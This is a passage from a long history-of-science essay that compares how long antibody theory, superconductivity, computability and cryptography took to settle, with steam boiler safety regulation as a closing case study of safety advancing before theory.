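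Accounts differ on how quickly immunologists changed their minds. De Lerma Barbaro and colleagues write that immunologists embraced Burnet's theory quickly, but Nossal remembered defending it as "a rather lonely battle". Fischer's 1964 review is better evidence than either because he wrote it at the time. He described several recent attempts to develop the enzyme theory further and objected that nobody had shown that the natural antibodies in Jerne's theory existed. Soderqvist considers the matter settled by a conference at Cold Spring Harbor, New York, in June 1967, where Burnet gave the opening address, so 1967 is a reasonable acceptance date.

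### Where the variety comes from

Burnet had not explained how lymphocytes come to have so many different receptors. Talmage thought animals inherit a gene for every kind of antibody. Lederberg thought they inherit only a few antibody genes, which mutate rapidly as lymphocytes multiply.

Supporters of inheritance gained an argument in the 1960s, when researchers worked out that each antibody combines two kinds of chain, heavy and light. If any heavy chain can pair with any light chain, 3,000 genes for each kind, or 6,000 in all, would give 9 million antibodies (3,000 × 3,000). Their opponents replied that an animal uses few of its antibodies in its lifetime, so natural selection would not protect the genes for the others and mutations would gradually ruin them.

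One end of a light chain varies from antibody to antibody, while the other hardly changes. In 1965 William Dreyer and Claude Bennett proposed a compromise in which the genes for the two ends are separate in the embryo and each lymphocyte joins one of the variable pieces to the constant one. Susumu Tonegawa confirmed this in 1976. He cut up DNA from embryos and from antibody-producing cells with the same enzymes and found that the pieces of the gene were arranged differently in the two. Later work showed that the gene for the variable end is itself assembled from two or three smaller segments and that mutation adds further variety, so both sides had been partly right.

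This finally answered the objection that had led immunologists to reject Ehrlich's theory. An animal can make antibodies against a chemical that never existed before because it inherits gene segments and combines them at random.

If a theory of antibodies must explain their variety, the settling date is therefore 1976 and the wait is 79 years. The main entry uses 1957 because Burnet's theory already explained how an antigen leads to an antibody, and immunologists could make predictions from it without knowing how the genes worked. They could also use it to design new methods. In the mid-1970s Georges Köhler and César Milstein fused antibody-producing cells with tumour cells to obtain clones that grow indefinitely and make a single antibody, a method that laboratories and drug companies still use.

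### Later disputes

Immunologists continued to argue about how the immune system is controlled. In 1969 Morten Simonsen and his colleagues pointed out that a surprisingly large share of an animal's lymphocytes react to tissue from other members of its species, which seemed to leave too few to respond to everything else. *Immunology (1955–1975)* (Forsdyke, 2012) describes how Jerne tried to defend clonal selection by proposing that animals inherit antibody genes aimed at the markers on such tissue. Jerne's proposal was wrong, but immunologists now think that the body's own markers influence which lymphocytes survive, as well as causing dangerous ones to be eliminated.

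In 1974 Jerne proposed that antibodies also recognise one another, forming a network that regulates itself. A commentary on *Immunology's Coming of Age*, a history of the field, notes that this never became a mainstream theory, though it influenced how immunologists think. In 1994 Polly Matzinger proposed the danger model, in which the immune system reacts to signs of damage more than to foreignness as such. According to *Immunology's Coming of Age*, the role that the distinction between self and non-self plays in tolerance is still controversial. But in both Jerne's network and Matzinger's model, lymphocytes have their receptors before they meet an antigen, and the ones that fit multiply, so neither theory adds to the count of frameworks.

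### How to count a return

Fischer wrote that with Jerne's theory "the pendulum has swung back" to Ehrlich after half a century, and Haurowitz dismissed it as a revival of Ehrlich's side-chain theory. It is unclear whether Jerne meant to revive that theory. De Lerma Barbaro and colleagues write that he referred explicitly to Ehrlich in 1955, but Forsdyke notes that Jerne did not cite Ehrlich and may not have known his work.

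If clonal selection is Ehrlich's theory with the details corrected, immunologists discarded only one framework, the template, and the strict count is one. This reading has some support, since Ehrlich was right that antibodies exist before the antigen arrives and that they sit on cells as receptors. But he wrongly thought the receptors were for taking in food, an idea immunologists did not revive when they returned to selection. He also did not limit each cell to one kind of receptor, and he could not explain the variety Landsteiner found.

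On a strict count, immunology went through two frameworks before it had a workable theory. Immunologists adopted Ehrlich's side-chain theory and then template theories, and gave up both, although Jerne and Burnet later revived part of Ehrlich's idea. Two is also the more useful figure for a forecast, because an immunologist who started work in 1900 and lived long enough would have had to change frameworks twice, and the second change was no easier even though it led back towards the first framework. Heat is a similar case, since Newton had thought of heat as motion long before the caloric theory became popular.

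The revival also complicates Stanford's worry that scientists fail to think of the right theory. Immunologists had thought of at least half of it, but ruled it out because they could not imagine how a body could hold so many designs. In 1940 a well-informed immunologist would probably have listed Ehrlich's idea among the field's past mistakes. A young field's discarded theories may therefore include part of the eventual answer, with no sign of which of them contains it.

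The template and enzyme theories count as one framework here because in both the antigen supplies the design. Jerne described them as two separate views in 1955, and counting them separately would raise the strict count from two to three. Arthur Silverstein's *A History of Immunology* groups the theories into antigen incorporation (Buchner's idea), side-chains, instruction and selection, which fits the lower figure. Buchner's idea was popular only briefly, so it belongs in the loose count. That count is six: Buchner's idea, Ehrlich's theory, the original template theory, Pauling's version, the enzyme theory and Jerne's circulating antibodies.

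| Case | Founding date | Settling date | Acceptance date | Founding to settling | Founding to acceptance | Strict count | Loose count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antibody formation | 1897 | 1957 | about 1967 | 60 years | about 70 years | 2 | 6 |

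## Superconductivity, computability and cryptography

We might expect a large profession of full-time researchers to find workable theories faster than Lavoisier, who collected taxes for a living, or Joule, who came from a family of brewers. Superconductivity is a test of this, because many of the best physicists of the twentieth century tried to explain it. Computability and cryptography are a different kind of test, because researchers in those subjects study definitions and theorems and can sometimes settle by proof what a chemist or biologist has to settle by experiment.

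### The failed theories of superconductivity

In 1911 Heike Kamerlingh Onnes of Leiden discovered that mercury loses all its electrical resistance at about four degrees above absolute zero. Schmalian (2010), in *Failed theories of superconductivity*, notes that the work was motivated in part by Lord Kelvin's wrong theory that resistance becomes infinite in extreme cold.

Physicists at the time treated the electrons in a metal as a gas whose particles keep colliding with the metal's ions. In this theory, developed by Paul Drude, a metal's conductivity is

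*σ* = *ne*²*τ*/*m*

where *n* is the number of electrons in a unit of volume, *e* and *m* are the charge and mass of an electron, and *τ* is the average time between collisions. Resistance can vanish only if *τ* becomes infinite, which means that the collisions stop. Nothing in the theory explained why they should stop suddenly at one temperature.

Sauer's *Einstein and the Early Theory of Superconductivity, 1919–1922* describes six early attempts to fill this gap. Johannes Stark, Frederick Lindemann, J. J. Thomson, Fritz Haber, Albert Einstein and Kamerlingh Onnes each proposed a different path or arrangement that would let electrons move freely. Einstein proposed that electrons passed around closed chains of molecules. He pointed out that such chains could not continue from one metal into another, so no supercurrent should cross a junction between two superconductors. Kamerlingh Onnes tested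 this prediction with lead and tin, and the current crossed. Einstein reported the result in a postscript to his own paper.

In the same paper, from 1922, Einstein wrote that physicists were "very far from being able to compose a theory". Schmalian agrees that the task was hopeless before Werner Heisenberg and Erwin Schrödinger formulated quantum mechanics in 1925 and 1926. By 1928 the new theory had explained much about magnetism and about electrons in crystals, and an explanation of superconductivity seemed likely to follow. The next theories failed too:

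| Physicist | Proposal | Why it failed |
|---|---|---|
| Niels Bohr and Ralph Kronig, 1932 | Electrons form a rigid crystal that slides through the metal as a whole | The electron crystal would get stuck on the metal's own lattice |
| Felix Bloch and Lev Landau, by 1933 | A superconductor's lowest-energy state contains a current | Bloch proved that it cannot |
| Léon Brillouin, 1933 | The current is a temporary state that an energy barrier keeps from decaying | Superconductivity turned out to be a stable equilibrium |
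| John Bardeen, 1941 | Small distortions of the lattice make some electrons behave as if they were very light | The lattice does matter, but for a different reason |
| Werner Heisenberg, 1947 | Electrical repulsion makes some electrons settle in fixed places | Fritz London showed that this could not produce superconductivity |
| Max Born and Kai Chia Cheng, 1948 | Forces from the ions give the electrons a net momentum | Bloch's proof applies here as well |
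| Fritz London, 1948 | A quantum effect called exchange attracts electrons to each other | The idea stayed vague, and exchange is not the cause in the metals then known |

Bloch's short proof starts by assuming that the lowest-energy state of *N* electrons has a nonzero total momentum *P*. Giving every electron a small extra momentum *δ* in the opposite direction changes only their kinetic energy, because the forces depend only on where the electrons are. The change is −*δP*/*m* + *Nδ*²/2*m*. If *δ* is small enough, the first term outweighs the second and the energy falls, so the original state was not the lowest.

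Bloch joked that his second theorem was that every theory of superconductivity can be disproved. Bohr withdrew his article at the proof stage because Bloch had criticised it. Kronig published anyway. Schmalian suggests that Kronig may have been thinking of 1925, when Wolfgang Pauli talked him out of publishing the idea that electrons spin. The idea was correct, and other physicists published it soon afterwards.

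### What London, Ginzburg and Landau contributed

Many of these theorists assumed that a superconductor is simply a perfect conductor. The French physicist Gabriel Lippmann had worked out in 1889 that if the magnetic field through a loop without resistance starts to change, it induces a current whose field exactly cancels the change. A metal that loses its resistance while in a magnetic field should therefore keep that field inside it, even after someone removes the magnet.

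In 1933 Walther Meissner and Robert Ochsenfeld found instead that a metal cooled in a magnetic field expels the field as it becomes superconducting. The metal's final state did not depend on whether it was cooled before or after the field was applied.

The brothers Fritz and Heinz London published equations for this in 1935. They began with the equation for a perfect conductor, which relates changes in the current *j* to changes in the magnetic field *B*, and removed the rates of change from both sides:

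- Perfect conductor: ∇ × ∂*j*/∂*t* = −(*ne*²/*mc*) ∂*B*/∂*t*
- Superconductor: ∇ × *j* = −(*ne*²/*mc*) *B*

Here ∇ × *j* measures how strongly the current circulates around a point, and *c* is the speed of light. The first equation allows any field inside the metal as long as it stays constant. The second makes the field fade below the surface over a distance *λ* = √(*mc*²/4π*ne*²). About 37 per cent of the field remains at a depth of *λ*, and less than 1 per cent remains at five times that depth.

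The Londons had described how superconductors behave without explaining how electrons produce that behavior. In 1950 Vitaly Ginzburg and Landau went further by describing all the superconducting electrons with a single quantum wave function, which is zero in the normal metal and grows as the metal cools below the transition temperature.

Their method came partly from Landau's failed theory of 1933. He had written the energy of a metal carrying a current *j* as

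*F*(*j*) = *F*(0) + (*a*/2)*j*² + (*b*/4)*j*⁴

with *b* positive and *a* changing sign at the transition temperature. Above that temperature *a* is positive, and the energy is lowest when there is no current. Below it *a* is negative, and the energy is lowest when *j*² = −*a*/*b*. Landau was wrong to think that this quantity was a current, but the mathematics was good. Ginzburg and Landau used a similar expansion for the wave function, and physicists have since applied the same method to magnets, liquid crystals and the early universe.

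### The theory of 1957 and its limits

In 1950, two American groups found that the transition temperature of a metal depends on the mass of its atoms. They compared isotopes of the same element, which differ in mass but have almost the same chemistry, so the vibrations of the lattice had to be involved. Herbert Fröhlich had predicted the effect. He and Bardeen independently showed that the vibrations can make electrons attract each other. An electron pulls nearby ions towards it, and because ions are heavy and slow, they are still displaced after the electron has gone. The extra positive charge then attracts a second electron.

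Physicists now had the right ingredients but could not derive superconductivity from them. Richard Feynman tried perturbation theory, which starts with electrons that do not attract each other and adds ever smaller corrections. He calculated very accurately but still found no superconducting state. Bardeen, Leon Cooper and Robert Schrieffer succeeded in 1957 with the BCS theory. In this theory, electrons form pairs that share one quantum state. Breaking a pair takes a minimum amount of energy, so at low temperatures ordinary collisions cannot disturb the current.

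The theory also explains Feynman's failure. If *g* is the strength of the attraction, the transition temperature is roughly proportional to *e*^(−1/*g*). As *g* approaches zero, this expression shrinks faster than any power of *g*, so a series of corrections in powers of *g* gives zero at every step. The exponential dependence on *g* also makes transition temperatures very low and very sensitive to the metal. Raising *g* from 0.2 to 0.3 multiplies the temperature by about five.

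The London equations and the Ginzburg–Landau theory don't count as discarded frameworks, because both survived, and Lev Gor'kov derived the Ginzburg–Landau theory from the BCS theory in 1959. The BCS theory has also lasted, but within a limited domain. *Magnetic superconductivity* (2024) points out that its general form does not specify what makes the electrons pair, and that researchers still don't agree on the cause for many materials.

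The best-known of these materials are the cuprates, copper compounds in which Georg Bednorz and Alex Müller discovered superconductivity at much higher temperatures in 1986. In *40 years of cuprate high-Tc superconductors*, Bathinda (2026) describes three schools of thought on how their electrons pair. The first attributes pairing to magnetic fluctuations, which would take the place of the lattice vibrations that pair electrons in ordinary metals. Anthony Leggett objected that these fluctuations come from the same electrons that form the pairs, so they should weaken as more electrons pair up. The second holds that electrons can pair even if all the forces between them are repulsive. The third, which follows Philip Anderson, relies on a magnetic interaction that favours opposite spins on neighbouring atoms. A 2022 experiment supports Anderson's idea, because the researchers found fewer electron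 pairs where moving charge between copper and oxygen takes more energy. However, Bathinda doubts that it can also explain the other families of unusual superconductors, which resemble the cuprates in many ways.

Cuprates are thus an unsettled case, and the wait for a workable theory of them will be at least 40 years. If a workable theory has to cover every superconductor, the whole field is still unsettled after 115 years.

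### Why the strict count for superconductivity is zero

Superconductivity had many theories but no shared framework before 1957. Most of the theorists knew their proposals were sketchy, and colleagues usually rejected the proposals within a few years. Chemists had spent a decade or more solving puzzles with phlogiston, but no group of researchers did the same with Einstein's chains or Kronig's crystal.

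The perfect conductor idea is the strongest candidate for a discarded framework. Einstein and his colleagues in Leiden used it to plan experiments in 1920, the Londons called it the "customary conception", and Heisenberg was still defending it after the Second World War. But it described how superconductors were supposed to behave, and physicists disagreed about what made them behave that way. If such a description is enough to count as a framework, the strict count rises to one.

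The loose count of 14 consists of the six early models, the seven theories in the table, and one by M. R. Schafroth that Schmalian omits. According to *Nonlinearities in Microwave Superconductivity* (2012), Schafroth proposed that superconducting metals contain charged bosons, particles that can all share one quantum state. Single electrons cannot do this, but pairs of electrons can behave similarly, so he was close to part of the answer. The count excludes Fröhlich's and Bardeen's work from 1950 onwards because Schmalian considers it incomplete, not wrong.

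The 46-year wait is almost the same as the 47 years for heredity. Some of the delay was a wait for quantum mechanics, since only 31 of those years came after 1926. The Nazi takeover of Germany and the war also dispersed or redirected many of the researchers. But a physicist making a forecast in 1911 could not have known that the field would need a new mechanics first.

### Computability and the decision problem

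In 1928 the mathematicians David Hilbert and Wilhelm Ackermann posed what they called the main problem of mathematical logic. They wanted a method for deciding whether any formula of first-order logic, the standard logic of "all", "some", "and" and "not", is provable. The method had to be mechanical, or *effective*. A person with pencil and paper had to be able to complete it in a finite number of steps by following a finite list of exact instructions, without needing any insight.

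Hilbert expected such a method to exist. If someone had found one, other mathematicians could have checked it without a general theory of methods. But to prove that no method would work, someone first had to define exactly what counts as a method.

One candidate failed almost immediately. It was a class of functions, now called primitive recursive, that Thoralf Skolem described in 1923. The class includes addition, multiplication (repeated addition) and powers (repeated multiplication). Applied to 3 and 3, these give 6, 9 and 27, and the next operation gives 7,625,597,484,987. Ackermann described a function that in effect moves on to the next operation each time its input goes up by one. A person with enough time and paper could calculate its values mechanically, but it grows faster than any primitive recursive function, so Skolem's class was too small to include every computable function.

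By 1936 there were four better candidates:

- Alonzo Church at Princeton used the *lambda calculus*, in which one calculates by repeatedly substituting one expression for another.
- Kurt Gödel, lecturing at Princeton in 1934, defined *recursive functions*, whose values follow from a set of equations by fixed rules.
- Alan Turing at Cambridge imagined a machine that reads and writes symbols on a tape, one square at a time.
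- Emil Post in New York imagined a worker who moves along a row of boxes and marks or empties them according to fixed directions.

Church and his student Stephen Kleene proved that the first two definitions pick out exactly the same functions. Turing learned of Church's work while preparing his own paper and added an appendix outlining a proof that his definition was equivalent too. *Mathematical works of Vladimir A. Uspensky* (2020) dates the appendix to 28 August 1936. Post wrote that he expected his own definition to be equivalent as well.

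Church and Turing each used their definitions to show that Hilbert's method cannot exist. A later textbook version of Turing's argument is the easiest to follow. Suppose a machine could take a description of any machine and its input and determine whether that machine would ever stop. One could then build a second machine that takes a description of a machine and stops only if the described machine would run forever when given its own description. Given its own description, the second machine would stop only if it did not stop, which is impossible, so the first machine cannot exist. Turing also showed how to write a statement about what a machine will do as a formula of first-order logic. A method for deciding which formulas are provable would therefore also determine whether a given machine stops, which the argument rules out.

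### Why convergence settled the matter

Nobody could prove that these definitions capture everything a person could calculate mechanically, because the everyday idea is too imprecise for a proof. Post called Church's proposal a "working hypothesis" and complained that presenting it as a definition hid the need to keep testing it.

The equivalence proofs showed that the definitions all include the same functions, so a problem that is unsolvable under one is unsolvable under all of them. Later definitions, such as the algorithms that Andrei Markov described in 1951, gave the same class of functions. Logicians could therefore disagree about which definition was most natural and still accept each other's theorems. Chemists, by contrast, had to choose between the rival phlogiston theories to predict the weight of a calx.

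Convergence does not prove that the definitions are correct, however. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997) reports that the logician Georg Kreisel asked what rules out "a systematic error" shared by all the definitions. Gödel seems to have had a similar worry. He told Church that the lambda calculus was "thoroughly unsatisfactory" as a definition, and he was not convinced by his own recursive functions either. Both definitions came out of Princeton, where the logicians knew one another's work, so their agreement was weaker evidence than it looks.

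Gödel changed his mind when he read Turing, who had started by analysing what a person does when calculating. Turing assumed that the person can distinguish only a finite number of symbols, see a limited number of squares at once, change one square at a time and be in one of a finite number of states of mind. A machine can copy every step such a person takes. This was a direct argument that the definition covers everything a person can calculate, and Turing had worked independently of Church. Post also independently reached a definition almost the same as Turing's.

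Convergence is therefore a good sign that a field is settling if researchers reach their definitions separately, can prove them equivalent, and have some further reason to think at least one is right. Logicians had all of this within eight years. They needed no new instruments, and a mathematician could check an equivalence proof in days. However, *Mathematical Informatics* (2026) finds that the proofs left a small formal gap in the equivalence because the original papers represent numbers in slightly different ways.

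The wait is also short because it is counted from a late date. Hilbert had called for a study of "decidability by a finite number of operations" in 1917, and his student Heinrich Behmann stated a general decision problem in 1921. Counting from those dates would make the wait 19 or 15 years. The strict count stays at zero, since Hilbert's belief in a decision method was a wrong guess about the answer and not an account of what computation is. The loose count is one, for the primitive recursive functions.

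### Perfect secrecy and its cost

People have used ciphers for thousands of years, but for most of that time they judged a cipher only by whether someone had broken it. *On the works of Avi Wigderson* (2023) credits Claude Shannon with giving cryptography a mathematical foundation. Shannon wrote his theory in a classified report in 1945 and published it as *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949).

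Shannon called a cipher *perfectly secret* if an eavesdropper who sees the encrypted message, or *ciphertext*, learns nothing about the original. The one-time pad is perfectly secret. Suppose the message is 1011 and the two parties share a random key, 0110. The sender flips each digit of the message where the key has a 1, which gives 1101. An eavesdropper who sees 1101 cannot rule out any of the sixteen possible messages, even with unlimited computing power, because for each message there is one key that would have produced 1101.

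However, Shannon proved that every perfectly secret cipher needs a key at least as long as the message. If a four-digit binary message had a three-digit key, an eavesdropper could try all eight keys and rule out at least eight of the sixteen possible messages. It is also unsafe to use a key twice, because comparing the two ciphertexts shows where the messages differ.

Long keys were tolerable for a few embassies but not for a large network. A thousand people who all want to write to each other privately need 499,500 keys, one for each pair, and each key must be as long as all the messages that pair will ever send.

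In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman showed how two people could agree on a secret key over a public channel. Suppose everyone knows the numbers 23 and 5. Alice secretly picks 6, divides 5⁶ by 23 and announces the remainder, 8. Bob secretly picks 15, divides 5¹⁵ by 23 and announces the remainder, 19. Alice then does the same with 19⁶ and Bob with 8¹⁵, but they keep the results to themselves. Both get 2, which is their shared key. An eavesdropper could find the key by trial and error with numbers this small, but with numbers hundreds of digits long this would take far too much computing.

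By Shannon's standard this method provides no security, because the public numbers completely determine the key. The same is true of every public-key method, so cryptographers could not use his theory to tell secure methods from insecure ones. They needed a theory of what an eavesdropper can work out in a reasonable time.

### A definition that made proofs possible

At first, cryptographers had no exact definition of security for public-key encryption. Preventing an eavesdropper from recovering whole messages was not enough. If a cipher always encrypts "yes" in the same way, an eavesdropper can encrypt "yes" and "no" with the public key and see which result matches the intercepted message.

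Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali solved this problem in a 1982 conference paper, *Probabilistic Encryption & How To Play Mental Poker Keeping Secret All Partial Information*. They made encryption random, so that the same message has many possible ciphertexts. In *Probabilistic Encryption* (1984), they set out the full theory, which requires that an eavesdropper with limited computing power be unable to extract any information about the message. Cryptographers often express this as a game in which an attacker chooses two messages and receives an encryption of one, picked at random. The cipher is secure if no attacker with realistic computing power can guess correctly noticeably more than half the time.

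Their own cipher encrypts one binary digit at a time. The receiver multiplies two secret prime numbers, say 7 and 11, and publishes the product, 77, along with a specially chosen number, here 6. To send a 0, the sender squares a random number and takes the remainder after dividing by 77. To send a 1, the sender also multiplies the square by 6 before taking the remainder. If the random number is 10, a 0 becomes 23 and a 1 becomes 61. The receiver can tell them apart because 23 leaves the same remainder as some perfect square when divided by 7 or by 11, and 61 does not. Someone who knows the product, which in practice has hundreds of digits, but not the primes has no known quick way to tell.

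The proof that the cipher is secure works by *reduction*:

1. Suppose an attacker can tell encryptions of 0 from encryptions of 1.
2. Take a number of the kind that the cipher produces, without knowing whether it came from a square.
3. Give it to the attacker as if it were a ciphertext. If the attacker answers 0, it probably came from a square, and if 1, it probably did not.
4. The attacker has therefore solved a problem that mathematicians have long found hard.

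The cipher is secure if that problem is hard, and proving this required an exact definition of security. *Quantum Security of Cryptographic Primitives* (2017) describes it as the modern standard for cryptographers to specify the cipher, the attacker's powers and the assumptions before they try to prove anything.

Nobody has proved the assumptions. Anyone who could factor large numbers quickly could break Goldwasser and Micali's cipher, and there is no proof that factoring is hard. Such a proof would also settle whether P equals NP, the open question of whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. A large quantum computer could factor quickly, so cryptographers have been preparing replacements that rely on other problems. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* that in December 2026 British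 officials confirmed a new discovery that threatens some algorithms now in use and is separate from an AI company's theoretical quantum attack on the replacements.

If an assumption fails, cryptographers have to abandon the ciphers that depend on it, but they can keep the definition and use it to judge new ones. That is a good reason to count the theory as workable. Another is that different definitions converged. Later in the 1980s, cryptographers proved that two versions of Goldwasser and Micali's definition were equivalent to one by Andrew Yao, who had started from Shannon's idea of information and limited the eavesdropper's computing power. Others have since strengthened the definition to cover attackers who do more than listen.

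### The count for the three fields

Shannon's framework counts as outgrown rather than refuted, because his theorems are still true and the one-time pad is still perfectly secret. In *An Efficient Probabilistic Public-Key Encryption Scheme Which Hides All Partial Information*, Manuel Blum and Goldwasser described their goal as perfect secrecy against eavesdroppers with limited time. One could therefore see the theory of 1984 as an extension of Shannon's, in which case the strict count would be zero and the settling date would be 1949, with no wait. They are separate frameworks in the main entry because Shannon's could not distinguish a good public-key method from a useless one. The loose count also includes the informal standard of the late 1970s, which required only that an eavesdropper could not recover the message.

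The acceptance dates are rough. By about 1960, physicists had connected the BCS theory with the older partial theories. Turing wrote in 1948 that logicians now agreed on his definition. In 1998, random encryption with a security proof of this general kind became part of the main industry standard for one common public-key method. Most specialists had therefore probably accepted these theories before those dates.

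| Case | Founding date | Settling date | Acceptance date | Founding to settling | Founding to acceptance | Strict count | Loose count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superconductivity | 1911 | 1957 | about 1960 | 46 years | about 49 years | 0 | 14 |
| Computability | 1928 | 1936 | by 1948 | 8 years | at most 20 years | 0 | 1 |
| Cryptography | 1949 | 1984 | by 1998 | 35 years | at most 49 years | 1 (outgrown) | 2 |

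## Steam boilers: safety before and alongside theory

Builders of steam engines had to keep boilers from exploding long before anyone had a sound theory of heat. On American rivers they made considerable progress without one, and some people hope AI alignment will too. This case doesn't add to the counts of frameworks and years, because safety practice improved rather than theory.

### From low pressure to high

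In Thomas Newcomen's pumping engine of 1712, steam filled a cylinder, cold water condensed it, and the weight of the outside air pushed the piston into the vacuum, so the boiler needed little more than atmospheric pressure. James Watt's engines burned much less fuel but kept the low pressure. Bartrip writes in *The State and the Steam-Boiler in Nineteenth-Century Britain* that eighteenth-century boilers rarely worked above 10 pounds per square inch and seldom exploded. There were also few of them, since British builders made only about 1,200 engines that century.

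Soon after 1800 Richard Trevithick and others began using steam at more than 30 pounds per square inch. These engines were economical but dangerous, and one exploded at Greenwich in September 1803. *Why programs fail and get hacked* (2005) quotes the historian Richard Hills, who explains that the boy trained to run the engine had gone off to catch eels, and a labourer stopped it without releasing the safety valve. Other users put bricks on their safety valves to get more pressure. Bartrip mentions a 12-year-old who had sole charge of boilers under four storeys of workers.

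The pull on the wall of a cylindrical boiler is the pressure times the radius, divided by the thickness of the plate. A typical boiler on a Mississippi steamboat was 42 inches across and made of quarter-inch iron. At 10 pounds of pressure per square inch, each square inch of iron in the wall had to withstand a pull of 840 pounds. At 110 pounds, the most that American law later allowed, the pull was 9,240 pounds, and rusting away half the plate's thickness would double it.

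A parliamentary committee counted 77 deaths from boiler explosions on land in Britain in the 1830s, 209 in the 1840s, 486 in the 1850s and 710 in the 1860s. The early figures are almost certainly too low. But Bartrip finds that deaths rose faster than engine horsepower between about 1840 and 1869, so more steam power alone does not explain the increase.

### The Franklin Institute's experiments

In the United States, most of the early explosions happened on steamboats. The historian Louis Hunter estimated that these explosions killed 3,270 people between 1816 and 1848. After an explosion on the *Helen McGregor* killed about 60 people at Memphis in 1830, the Treasury paid the Franklin Institute, a Philadelphia society for the mechanical arts, to find out why boilers burst. Historians consider this payment the first federal grant for scientific research.

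Engineers had several theories about why boilers exploded. Some thought that water in an overheated boiler broke down into oxygen and hydrogen, and that the hydrogen exploded. Others thought that water pumped into a very hot boiler turned instantly into steam at enormous pressure. Many steamboat men believed that only a sudden rise in pressure could burst a boiler.

Alexander Dallas Bache, a professor of natural philosophy, led the tests. Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion* describes the two boilers his team built, a glass cylinder 14 inches long with brass ends and an iron one three feet long, set in a brick furnace. When they pumped water into hot steam, the pressure fell, and adding more water lowered it further. They also showed that the water did not break down into hydrogen and oxygen. In an abandoned quarry, they fed steam slowly into a boiler until it blew up, which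 showed that a boiler could explode without a sudden rise in pressure. A second group, under Walter Johnson, built a machine to measure the strength of iron and copper at high temperatures.

The institute reported in 1836 and 1837, when physicists were giving up the caloric theory of heat for the wave theory. Bache's results came from measurement and did not depend on either theory. Neither Carnot's theory of engines nor Clausius's later correction of it could predict when an iron plate would tear.

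They also had little effect on river steamboats for years, partly because the institute printed only 500 separate copies of the report. Confusion about the causes of explosions continued until at least 1848, and in 1849 the Commissioner of Patents issued 10,000 copies of a new report with long extracts from the old one.

One device that came out of this research, the Evans safety guard, apparently did not work well. It used an alloy that melted when the boiler got too hot, which warned the engineer. Bernhardt (2008), in *The Practical Engineers' Rebellion*, calls it the direct product of a government-funded laboratory. The Treasury had put it on hundreds of steamboats by 1855, but engineers called it "humbug", and it was gone by the early 1860s.

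### What made steamboats safer

Congress passed its first steamboat safety law in 1838, after the *Moselle* exploded near Cincinnati and killed about 150 people. The law required inspections but did not specify what inspectors should check. Their only pay was a $5 fee from the boat's owner for each inspection, and many inspections were careless or fraudulent.

The second law, in 1852, was much stricter, though none of its measures required thermodynamics. Every year, inspectors had to fill each boiler with water and pressurize it to one and a half times its working pressure. This *hydrostatic test* is fairly safe because water, unlike steam, barely expands when a boiler gives way. The law also required a reliable supply of water, a safety valve locked against tampering by the crew, and iron stamped according to its quality. Inspectors could license engineers and order repairs.

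Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi (1994), in *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux*, compared explosions on the western rivers with the distance that passengers and crew travelled. One person travelling one mile is a *person-mile*. Averaging their yearly rates gives these figures:

| Period | Explosions per billion person-miles | Deaths per billion person-miles |
|---|---|---|
| 1825–1830 | 54 | 390 |
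| 1831–1838 | 20 | 208 |
| 1839–1852 | 9 | 88 |
| 1853–1860 | 2 | 28 |

The explosion rate had thus fallen by more than 80 per cent before the 1852 law took effect. It also halved after the 1838 law, but Langlois and colleagues found that the law made no measurable difference once they allowed for the existing trend. They attribute the trend to better machinery and better management. Most of the technical improvements were small and made by mechanics whose names nobody recorded.

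One of these improvements was the "doctor pump", which kept feeding water to the boilers while a boat was docked. Boats usually exploded at or near a dock, where the crew kept the fires burning so that they could leave quickly. The ordinary feed pump ran off the main drive shaft, so it stopped when the boat did. The water level then fell, and the fire overheated and weakened the exposed metal. Engineers adopted the doctor pump because they knew that low water and explosions went together, though they did not know why.

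The doctor pump became common only just before 1852, so it cannot explain the earlier fall, and it makes the effect of the second law harder to judge. If the earlier trend had continued, explosions per person-mile from 1853 to 1860 would have been about 2.7 times as frequent as they were. Langlois and colleagues attribute most of this improvement to the law, especially the hydrostatic tests. New pumps and gauges and stronger boiler ends probably helped too. But the change in trend fits 1852 better than 1848 or 1850, which suggests that the law mattered.

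Travel was getting safer, but the public had little reason to notice. Traffic grew about fortyfold between 1825 and 1852, and by these estimates annual deaths rose from 30 to nearly 240. Disasters continued after the 1852 law. In 1865 three boilers exploded on the *Sultana*, and more than 1,500 people died.

### Inspection, insurance and codes on land

British factory owners tried voluntary inspection. In Manchester in 1855, the engineer William Fairbairn founded an association whose members paid 30 shillings a year for each boiler. Its inspectors could only advise. The association paid nothing if a boiler burst, so from 1859 rival companies sold inspection and insurance together. The government did not set up regular inquiries into explosions until 1882, and even then it did not require inspection.

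By that time deaths had already fallen, from an average of 71 a year in the 1860s to 41 a year from 1878 to 1885, although the use of steam had grown greatly. Bartrip lists several possible reasons, including steel plates, machine riveting, inspection, better medical care and a law that made employers liable for injuries, but he cannot separate their effects. Inspection is unlikely to be the main reason, because in 1870 independent inspectors covered fewer than 20,000 of at least 100,000 boilers, and witnesses suggested that the owners who paid for inspection were careful anyway.

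Leveson argues in *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* that safety devices failed because engineers did not understand what happened inside a boiler, and that accidents fell quickly only after the science improved, well after 1850. The British figures fit her dates, but many other things changed in the same years. Her dates do not fit American rivers, where the explosion rate fell steeply from the 1820s, while engineers were still arguing about hydrogen. Leveson is right, though, that new technology can advance faster than the knowledge needed to make it safe, as happened when boiler pressures rose after 1800.

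American boilers on land improved later. An insurance company's records, reported in Scientific American's *Steam Boilers Are Exploding Everywhere*, show 170 explosions and 259 deaths in 1880. Owners also kept raising the pressure, from a typical 30 pounds in 1850 to 80 in 1890, according to *The True Harnessing of Steam*, a history by the American Society of Mechanical Engineers. Fitch's *Some Distinctive Features of Steam Boiler Underwriting* reports that inspectors recorded nearly 1.7 million defects between 1906 and 1915, about 11 per cent of them dangerous.

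In 1905 a boiler explosion wrecked a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, and killed 58 people. The state then appointed a board to write boiler rules. One of its rules limited cast-iron boilers to 25 pounds of pressure. In 1914, 111 years after the Greenwich explosion, ASME produced a general code for building boilers. Some manufacturers and railway managers fought it, but ASME says 49 of the 50 states eventually adopted parts of it as law.

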